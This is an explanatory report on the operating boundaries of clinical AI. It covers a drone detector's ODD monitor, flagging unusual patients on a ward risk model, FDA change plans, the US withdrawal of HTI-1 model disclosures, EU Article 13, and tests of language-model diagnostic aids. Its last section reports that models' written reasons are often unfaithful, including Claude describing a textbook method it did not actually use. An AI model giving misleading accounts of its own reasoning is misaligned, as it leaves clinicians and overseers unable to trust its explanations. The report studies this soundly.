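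The detector reduced each picture to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (used as a measure of contrast) and the share of the picture made up of edges. A safety switch treated the model's detections as trustworthy only if the picture passed both the rules and the detector.

The flights produced 6,993 pictures. The researchers picked 587 at random, marked 684 objects in them by hand and measured the model's performance. They then excluded the pictures taken outside the limits on height, speed and camera angle.

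| | All flights | Flights within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were right) | 74% | 96% |
| Recall (share of marked objects detected) | 51% | 87% |

Missed objects fell from 49% to 13%, and wrong detections from 26% to 4%. Misses matter more for safety because the aircraft could land on someone. A wrong detection usually just delays the landing, provided the aircraft can wait or land elsewhere. Some misses may be less serious than that, since a detection counted only if its outline matched the hand-drawn one closely enough.

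However, the monitor didn't help the model find any more mannequins. The figures improved because the researchers left out pictures taken in the conditions where the model did worst, and those pictures also contained mannequins. The safety benefit depends on a pilot looking at the picture when the monitor flags the model as unreliable. The researchers deliberately broke at least one limit on six of the twelve flights, so a monitor would probably improve the figures less on routine flights. Even within the ODD, the model missed about one object in eight, which is far too many for an aircraft to land using the model alone.

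For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the pictures. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so rules on height, speed and camera angle would not have flagged the flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on other flights. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any cut-off between those values would have separated the two sets of pictures completely.

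This is a clear result for one artificial fault, and Torens and colleagues conclude only that detecting blur this way might be feasible. A detector without the edge measure would have missed the blur. All the flights took place in good daylight. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), from a follow-up project, describes simulations of rain, snow, fog and changing daylight that should test the edges of an ODD, but it doesn't report results yet.

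### How many flags would be right on the ward?

Suppose 2% of the ward model's patients are outside its boundaries. A detector flags 95% of them and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the boundaries | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Inside the boundaries | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags, or 28%, are right because the condition is rare, which is also why most of the model's alerts are false. With a stricter cut-off, the detector might flag 80% of the patients outside the boundaries and 1% of those inside. It would then give about 26 flags, 16 of them right, but it would miss four patients instead of one. Torens and colleagues describe the same trade-off for pictures. If the detector rejects more of them, the remaining detections should be more reliable, but the pilot will more often have none to use.

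These counts are for patients scored once. If the software scored patients every hour and each score had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the share of patients inside the boundaries with at least one false flag in a day would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

The real share would be lower, because a patient's readings change slowly, but it could still be high enough for nurses to stop paying attention. The drone team's design counts the flagged pictures from the past 30 seconds, which helps the pilot tell a brief problem from a lasting one. A hospital could similarly wait for two flags in a row, though this would delay the warning by an hour.

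### What should happen after a flag?

Withholding the score, which engineers call abstention, can lose correct alerts, so it may not be the safest response. The number lost depends on which patients the detector wrongly flags. Among 10,000 patients, it would wrongly flag 490. If 2% of those 490 had the event, the same rate as on the ward generally, the hospital would lose about 6 of its 120 correct alerts. But very sick patients often have unusual readings, so the rate among those flagged could be higher. If it were 10%, the hospital would lose about 29 correct alerts, or almost a quarter.

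Epic advises users of its revised sepsis model to disregard some first-hour scores, which amounts to abstaining. This left out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. The reported sensitivity of 60% excludes these patients, much as the drone model's recall of 87% excludes its worst flights. Abstention can therefore improve a model's published figures without helping any of the people it leaves out.

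When the system withholds a score, it also needs to show why. If the screen is just blank, a nurse may assume there is no alert.

The software could instead show the score with a warning. This keeps the correct alerts, but a busy nurse would have to judge when to ignore the score, and almost three warnings in four would be false. Warnings from a rule, such as "Breathing rate is nine hours old", are easier to use than warnings from a detector, such as "unusual patient", because they show the nurse what to do. EASA wants information about unsafe operating conditions to reach users in time for them to act, and Torens and colleagues suggest several levels of warning before the system leaves its ODD. On a ward, the software could prompt the nurse for a new reading an hour before the old one expires.

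The hospital can also fall back on its usual procedure, with a nurse calculating NEWS or using the chart meant for the patient's group. At three minutes each, the 68 flags per 1,000 patients would take about three and a half hours of nursing time, and the fallback will miss some events too. In the air taxi, automated landing would switch off and the pilot would take over, with the camera picture always available.

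Repeated switching between the model and the fallback also causes problems. Torens and colleagues ask whether a learned component may resume work after its inputs return to normal or must stay off. A ward score that disappears and comes back every hour would be confusing, so a hospital might keep a patient on the fallback until the next routine check.

The response should depend on which check raised the concern. When a patient falls outside a known limit, the software should withhold the score, give the reason and direct staff to the fallback. When a detector flags a patient as unusual, it is better to show the score with a warning and continue the usual observations, because most of these flags are false alarms. A lasting fall in performance concerns every patient, so the hospital should retest the model and consider turning it off in the meantime.

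### How updates move the boundaries

If the ward model's developers retrain it with records from five rural hospitals and it passes its tests there, those hospitals are now inside its boundaries. But the old test results apply only to the old version, so the developers must retest the groups that were already inside the boundaries. They must also refit the detector, or it will keep comparing patients with the old training data and may flag rural patients as unfamiliar.

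In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a 2022 law authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, may make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected effects.

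*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises what a developer's plan for changing a model should settle in advance. The plan should state whether each change will be automatic or manual, whether it will apply at all sites or only some, and how often updates may occur. It should specify the training and test data, what triggers retraining, the results a new version must achieve, and how the developer will check that nothing else got worse. It should also cover monitoring after the update and the criteria for returning to an earlier version.

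A plan can't change the intended use, and it generally can't change the stated conditions and patients for which the device is meant. For the ward model, that would probably have these consequences:

| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on newer records to reduce false alerts | Yes, if the plan sets the required results |
| Accept readings from another make of oxygen monitor | Yes, if the plan specifies the monitors |
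| Improve the score for patients over 90, who are already in the intended population | Probably |
| Include pregnant women, whom the developers exclude | Probably not |
| Predict events over 48 hours instead of 24 | No, because this is a new claim |

Even an improvement can go beyond the plan. The FDA's December 2024 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* gives the example of a developer who plans to retrain an intensive-care monitor to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. One retrained version has the same false-alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but it can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The plan would cover a reduction in false alarms, but not the new prediction. Brown and Szewczyk report the same distinction in the 2025 edition.

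The December edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, because small losses can add up. If the ward model's developers accepted a two-point loss of sensitivity at each update and compared only with the previous version, sensitivity could fall from 60% to 50% over five updates without any version failing a test. If a new version fails and the developer can't fix the problem, the FDA expects the developer to record the failure and not release the change.

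The FDA may require labelling to state that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, according to Brown and Szewczyk, the labelling should summarise what changed, the evidence for the change and the inputs or outputs it affects. It should also explain how users will hear about changes, for example through release notes or a version history. A hospital needs this information before the update, because its own alert threshold and performance records apply to the old version. Under the December edition, developers should consider whether users will be able to read the labelling before an update or decline the update, but they don't have to offer either option.

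The guidance is not binding, and it applies only to devices that developers intend to modify. A model that never changes therefore needs no plan, even though drift can affect it just as badly. Makers of such devices still have to report adverse events, but a gradual loss of sensitivity may never appear as one. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also required the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee monitoring after deployment.

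## What must developers disclose, what do they publish, and is it used?

Since January 2025, US rules have given hospitals a standard way to get most of the facts a system description should contain. The government will withdraw those rules on 28 December 2026, partly because developers reported that most clinicians ignored the information. The European Union has a similar requirement, but it will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

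### The American disclosure list

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having it, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). By changing the certification criteria, ONC could influence the software used in almost every hospital in the country.

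ONC (2024) made such a change in its HTI-1 rule. The change applied to decision-support tools based on "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" (quoted in Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This definition depends on how a tool works, not on whether the FDA treats it as a medical device. Developers did not have to include such tools in certified software, but if they did, they had to supply a list of facts about each tool, called source attributes.

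The list for predictive tools had 31 items, all of which developers had to write in plain language. The first items were the developer's name, the source of funding and the meaning of the output, followed by the intended use, patients and users. Developers also had to state which uses and patients the tool was unsuitable for, who was included in the training data, and whether the model used characteristics such as race or sex as inputs. Other items covered test results, fairness, monitoring and updates.

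Several items concerned tests on data from outside the developer's own sources, including who ran them and where. If nobody had run such a test, the software had to show that the information was not available. The ward model's developers tested it only at their three original hospitals, so they could not have left these items out.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes two further duties. Certified software had to let selected hospital users write or revise source attributes, for example to describe a model the hospital had built itself. Developers also had to publish information about how they managed the risks of their predictive tools. Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* calls the year developers had to build all this "a formidable challenge".

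ONC promoted the list to clinicians as well as developers. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

### Why the government withdrew it

A year later, the agency proposed to "fully remove the artificial intelligence (AI) 'model card' requirements", according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It removes the source attributes, the functions for viewing and editing them, and the requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools. It also ends the duty to keep this information up to date.

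At the proposal stage, ONC's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to the National Law Review. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also argues that, with fewer requirements to meet, developers "will have more time to support providers' specific technological needs".

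The reports about clinicians may well be accurate, but they come from the companies that have to provide the source attributes. They also don't show why clinicians didn't use them. A doctor who had to ask her manager for the source attributes may never have known they existed.

The expected savings are large. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers should save $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing indefinitely. At the government's discount rate of 7%, the present value of these savings is about

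$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion,

which is close to the figure in the headline. This is the saving from the whole rule, though, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview* (2026) likewise estimates that the original proposal would have saved developers an average of 4,000 hours each in the first year, but that proposal would have removed 34 criteria. Neither figure shows how much the source attributes cost.

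TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision-support requirements as they were. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that, without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal and dropped 20 of the 34 planned removals, but it did not change its plan for the source attributes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed ONC's decision to delay changes to its separate rules against withholding health data. It also welcomed several of the certification changes but did not specify which.

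The hospitals object partly because each of them has to repeat the same work. Suppose the ward model's developers need 100 hours to write the list, and they sell the model to 200 hospitals. If each hospital instead spends five hours getting the same facts by email, the developers save 100 hours but the hospitals spend 1,000.

Some commenters feared that developers would bring back formerly required functions as paid extras. A hospital could then have to pay for a model card that the law used to guarantee. ONC replied to the general complaint about shifted costs that customers probably already pay for the removed functions. If developers keep charging for one, customers may now see its price separately. Legal 500 notes that ONC expects developers to invest their savings rather than cut prices.

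The agency also argues that widely used functions will remain without a mandate, because removing a criterion doesn't require anyone to delete software. This is convincing for a patient's family history, which record systems have stored for years, but less so for source attributes, which developers have had to support for only two years and which they say few clinicians look at.

### Duties that remain in the United States

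Developers still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, as the National Law Review points out.

The FDA's device rules still apply to the ward model, and developers of exempt software still have a reason to describe it well, because their exemption partly depends on the description. Removing HTI-1's description requirement most affects tools that are neither devices nor clinical advice, such as one that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, because HTI-1 may have been the only federal rule that required a description of them.

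In its 2024 leaflet, ONC presented the disclosures as a way to help clinicians comply with the federal rule against discrimination in the use of decision-support tools. That obligation continues, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model uses race as an input will have to get the answer from the developer without a certification rule to support its request.

ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, which Legal 500 says could appear in draft before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the rule would restore any disclosure requirements.

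### Article 13 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use, and Article 13 specifies what these must contain. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the organisation that uses the system (the hospital, for the ward model) must be able to understand it.

Article 13 and the American list overlap a good deal, but each has items that the other lacks.

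| Subject | HTI-1 source attributes | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Intended purpose |
| Warnings | Unsuitable uses, settings and patients; known risks and limits | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may cause harm, including foreseeable misuse |
| Data | Who was included and excluded, and how well they represent the intended patients | Input specifications and other relevant information about the data, when appropriate |
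| Performance | Validity and fairness in test data | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them; results for particular groups, when appropriate |
| Tests on outside data | Who ran them, where and with what results, or a notice that nothing is available | No separate item |
| Reasons for one output | No separate item | Any technical means of explaining it, where applicable |
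| Human oversight | No separate item | The measures needed, including help with interpreting outputs |
| Changes | How often the developer monitors and updates the model | Changes planned in advance, expected lifetime and maintenance |

The phrases "when appropriate" and "where applicable" give developers a lot of discretion. A developer could decide that results for patients over 90 are not appropriate to report, and a hospital would have to contest that decision. The American list was more precise about missing evidence.

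Article 13's performance requirements come closer to a list of operating boundaries. The ward model's developers would have to state the accuracy the hospital can expect and the known circumstances that could change it, such as missing blood results. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, so the instructions should include a warning against reducing observations for patients with low scores.

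Article 26 requires organisations to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions, so a stated boundary also limits what a hospital may do. This protects patients if the boundaries are sensible, but it gives developers another reason to draw them narrowly.

A medical device counts as high-risk if it uses AI and an independent body must assess it before sale. European device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs treatment decisions, so the ward model would count as high-risk. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

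Article 13 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device regulations that would also move those regulations to a different part of the Act's annex. Article 13's requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission wrote them into device law.

Until then, the existing device regulations apply. They require instructions that state the intended purpose, patients, users, performance and any remaining risks, but they have no specific item on training data.

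### What developers publish

Researchers have checked several kinds of document against lists of what they should contain. The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises a device. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined these summaries in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored a larger set. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) looked at what European developers publish about radiology software. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) studied the documents Epic gives its customers, in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*.

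| Audit | Sample | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Summaries of 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023 | Whether each fact was present | 47% gave no study design, 53% no training sample size, 96% no patient demographics |
| *Evaluating transparency* | Summaries of 1,012 devices | 17 points for facts about the model, its data and its performance | Average of 3.3 points |
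| Fehr and colleagues | Public documents on 14 radiology products | 55 questions, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 | Median of 29%, range 6% to 61% |
| Lu and colleagues | Documents on 12 Epic models | 220 items drawn from 15 reporting guidelines | Median of 39% of applicable items, range 31% to 47% |

Lin and colleagues also found that only 24% of the 691 summaries reported sensitivity and 22% reported specificity. A doctor could therefore make a table of true and false alerts, like the one for the ward model, for fewer than a quarter of the devices. Three summaries reported patient outcomes.

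The documents have improved slowly, and most of the gaps remain. According to *Evaluating transparency*, the average score rose by 0.88 points, less than one item out of 17, after the FDA published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

However, a developer may have told the FDA far more than the summary includes, and may also tell customers more, such as in the device's manual. The summaries also go back to 1995, long before anyone proposed model cards. These audits are good evidence that an outsider can't find out much about a typical device, but weaker evidence about what a hospital learns after signing a contract.

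The Epic audit comes closer to answering that question because it covers documents written for customers. A hospital reading them would have found fewer than half of the recommended items. Lu and colleagues found that information about reliability and fairness was often missing, including tests at outside sites and results for different groups of patients. A hospital would need this information to judge whether its patients fall inside a model's boundaries. The audit is from 2022, before HTI-1, and covers one company.

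Low scores should be interpreted with care because nobody needs all 220 items, which come from 15 guidelines with different purposes. A document that satisfied them all would be too long for most readers. In the European audit, the median of 29% corresponds to 16 out of 55 points, but some of the questions concerned ethics and data protection and would not help a radiologist decide whether to trust a result. Fehr and colleagues also found few warnings about use in particular patient groups or medical settings, which is more worrying.

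High scores can also mislead. An auditor who checks whether a document states an outcome would give the ward model a point for "deterioration", even though the word is too broad, and would accept "94% accurate" as a performance figure. These audits measure whether information is present, but finding out whether readers understand it would require testing them.

### Does a description change what people do?

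There is little evidence on whether clinicians use model descriptions. Developers' reports to ONC suggest that most clinicians do not view source attributes, but there seem to be no published hospital data on who opens them, how long they spend reading and what they do next. Experiments on explanations of individual outputs don't answer the question, because those explanations appear on the screen with the output, while clinicians normally have to look for a description of the model.

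Some experiments outside medicine address the question more directly. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model was and then showed them how well it performed. The stated accuracy affected how much people trusted the model, but its effect depended on the accuracy they observed.

This suggests that a description matters most before staff have experience with a model. On a ward with 61 alerts per 1,000 patients, nurses will soon form their own view of how often alerts are right. They won't learn from the alerts how many patients the model misses, so a written figure for missed events should stay useful for longer than one for false alerts. Nobody appears to have tested this on nurses.

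Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested more directly whether stating a system's limits helps its users, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They asked 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds with the help of an AI system. Some participants also received short descriptions of how the system performed on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the system's failures and rely on it more where it was strong.

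The result is encouraging for operating boundaries because they also state which types of case a model handles badly. But the participants weren't clinicians, mistakes about birds were harmless, and the researchers made sure that people had the descriptions. A nurse would get the same benefit only if she saw the warning when she had such a patient. "Nobody has tested this score on pregnant women" is more likely to work on screen beside a pregnant patient's score than in a manual.

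### Useless at the bedside, or written for someone else?

Low use may mean that disclosure has failed, because developers spend time on documents that clinicians don't open and patients are no safer. ONC has in effect adopted this view, and no published trial contradicts it.

The descriptions may instead be meant mainly for committees and auditors rather than clinicians at the bedside. A purchasing committee reads a description once before choosing a model, a safety committee reads it after an incident, and an auditor reads it to check what the developer claimed. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes source attributes partly as a way to help organisations evaluate whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

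Counts of how often people open a system description can't show whether they ignore it or read it once and remember it. Suppose a hospital's ward model produces 732 alerts a year, and each of the 50 ward nurses reads the description once during training. The hospital will record 50 openings, and the developer could report that users ignored the description for 93% of alerts, although every nurse had read it. If only a committee of six read it, the count would be lower still.

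Yet the committee's reading of the description could matter more than any other reader's. At a hospital where the event occurs in 0.5% of cases, about 6% of the ward model's alerts would be right. A committee that worked this out from the description and rejected the model would spare the nurses about 600 false alerts a year but lose about 36 correct ones, so it would want to compare the model with the points score its nurses already use.

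A compulsory list may also affect developers before anyone reads it, because a company that has to publish "not available" next to external testing has a reason to run a test. Records of clinicians' clicks would not capture this effect, and there is no good evidence of how large it is.

The government's original aims included both audiences. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that officials wanted clinical users to have a consistent set of basic information for assessing algorithms. Low use by clinicians is therefore evidence that HTI-1 fell short of part of its purpose. It is much weaker evidence against the list's use by committees. ONC's published reason concerns clinical users.

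Some indirect evidence suggests that hospitals need the information. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had not run these tests had to rely mostly on what developers told them. The evidence is only partial because the survey did not show whether anyone at those hospitals read the documentation.

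The American Hospital Association's request to keep the list is another sign that some hospital staff use it. But hospitals also had a financial reason to oppose any change that moves work from developers to them.

On balance, the evidence justifies moving the information needed at the bedside out of long documents and onto the screen, where a nurse will see it, but not abolishing the list for everybody. ONC based its case on the readers who had the least time to use the list.

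Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group should manage this easily, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with low operating margins and those outside larger health systems were less likely to test models locally. A small rural hospital may also have the patients who differ most from those in the training data, and from 28 December it will have to ask the developer how they differ.

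## Can a language model be described and bounded in the same way?

The ward model has one task, 24 inputs and training records that its developers can count. Many newer decision aids instead use a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same model can summarise a letter or suggest a diagnosis, and it accepts almost anything a person can type.

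Suppose the hospital buys such an aid to go with the ward model. After an alert, a doctor enters a few sentences about the patient, and the aid suggests possible causes and tests. The aid's developer pays another company, the supplier, for access to the language model rather than training one itself, and adds written instructions (the prompt) and a collection of guidelines for the software to search.

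### What the developer can still write

| Entry | Ward model | Language-model aid |
|---|---|---|
| Task and user | Risk of intensive care or death within 24 hours, for ward staff | Possible causes of an alert, for ward doctors |
| Training data | 120,000 admissions to three hospitals, 2018 to 2022 | Only what the supplier chooses to publish |
| Reference sources | None | A dated list of the guidelines the aid searches |
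| Inputs | 24 chart entries, with units and ranges | Facts the doctor must include, but no numerical range for free text |
| Test results | Sensitivity and specificity at one threshold | Results for the named task, including repeated and reworded questions |
| Version | 2.1 | The aid's version and the supplier's model version |

The biggest gap in a language model's system description is the training data. Suppliers of the leading commercial models don't publish a full account of the text they used, so the aid's developer can't pass one on. Even a complete list would be less useful than the ward model's, because web pages and books aren't a sample of patients, and a doctor couldn't tell from the list whether her own patients were well represented. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, warn that most training data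 come from high-income health systems, so a model may be a poor fit for the diseases and resources of poorer countries. A developer can repeat this general warning, but only a local test can show whether it matters in a particular setting.

Numerical ranges cannot define the limits of a language model's input, because a doctor may write "breathing fast" without giving a number. The nearest equivalent is a checklist of facts that every question must contain, such as age, current drugs and recent test results. There is some evidence for which facts to require. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy dropped sharply when laboratory and diagnostic results were missing, while GPT-4o was more stable across kinds of missing information.

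The description should also state how often the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance. The ward model's description doesn't need this entry, since the same 24 inputs always give the same score. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical exam questions ten times each. On average, between 73% and 96% of the runs gave the same answer, depending on the model. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 92%. If every question were equally unstable, two doctors who asked it the same question would both get the usual answer about 85% of the time (0.92² ≈ 0.85). Developers can reduce the randomness, but they should still measure what remains.

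A version number may not cover every part of a product. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a product that stayed at version 1.0.0 throughout the study. The product runs on another company's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so its version number doesn't identify them. Agweyu and colleagues are more specific and give the release of GPT-4o (May 2025) and its settings. If the supplier replaces a model, the product's old test results no longer apply, even if its developer has changed nothing.

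### Does the wording change the advice?

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether language models give different advice when a patient's story is told differently. They used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases, either swapping or removing the patient's gender or making the description more colourful or more hesitant. Five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

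On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%. With the colourful wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that was less accurate on the original cases, never lost more than 3.6 points. A hospital that chose a model for its accuracy on the original cases would therefore not have chosen the one least affected by the wording.

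A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, and then the advice should change too. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the four kinds of rewrite, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. Physicians gained 0.8 points, but their stability is partly a result of how the cases were selected, so the models' losses are more informative. All five models are old by late 2026, and the losses may be larger or smaller for current ones.

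Bolla and colleagues also reworded their exam questions, and the models kept their original answer for between 49% and 90% of the new versions. Some of the changed answers may be justified. In the example they print, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the rewrite replaced a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features". A doctor might also answer differently without those details.

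Opinions included in a question can also affect a model's accuracy. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when someone else's wrong opinion was stated assertively, and it advises users to hedge. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. Turning the written cases into ordinary conversations changed accuracy by no more than six points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient's account reflected a cognitive bias.

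The developer of the hospital's aid could take a few hundred past alerts, have doctors describe each one in several ways, and publish how often its suggestions changed. This would directly measure sensitivity to wording, but only for the wordings tested.

### What happened when clinicians used one

The largest of the recent trials took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an aid called AI Consult. The aid used GPT-4o to read the officer's entries in the patient's record and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back or a missed diagnosis.

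Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the aid and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant. They differ in direction partly because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the group with the aid, and at another only 90 of 675 were, so the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The trial could detect a halving of treatment failures, and the researchers conclude that any real benefit is probably modest.

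Physicians who reviewed a sample of records rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group with the aid. They also reviewed 1,000 outputs with a red signal, and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is reassuring about the aid's warnings, but it doesn't show how often the aid gave green when it should have given red. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of these cases, and the physicians thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716. Since most of the advice was sound, many officers had probably ignored good suggestions.

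Cusacovich and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a setting that was easier to control. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. The physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one 62.3% of the time without the aid and 74.6% with it. When the aid's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't. That difference may be due to chance, but it is large enough to be a concern. The physicians without the aid weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison favors the aid. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer.

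Earlier trials on written cases also had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one that gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and conventional reference sources or those sources alone. The GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher on diagnosis, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. In another trial, of 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on treatment decisions than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case.

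### Do the written reasons show how the model got its answer?

A doctor can ask a language model why it suggested a blood clot and get a fluent explanation. Many models also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Neither kind of text necessarily shows how the model reached its answer, so the black-box problem remains. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 14 of 35 medical AI papers relied on such text as a true account of the model's workings.

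Some researchers argue that a language model's written reasons for an answer are often not faithful, meaning that they don't identify the factors that produced it. One of their examples comes from a study that traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations that ran at the same time. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation was correct arithmetic but left out much of what had produced the answer.

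*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the part of the question each reason relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on their six models and got 23.3%.

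A reason can be true even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, so these figures don't mean that 90% or 77% of the reasons were false. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray. A doctor would diagnose pneumonia, and would do the same if any one of these were missing, but could still honestly cite all four. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time can't capture such combinations. The test can also make a fact seem to matter when it doesn't, because a model that is nearly evenly split between two answers may switch after any edit. That could explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited facts seemed to matter more when the model was wrong or inconsistent.

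Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing passages improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign that the models invented their reasons afterwards. But they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and GPT-5 started with only eight wrong answers. On balance the removals did harm, lowering overall accuracy by one to five points for all three models.

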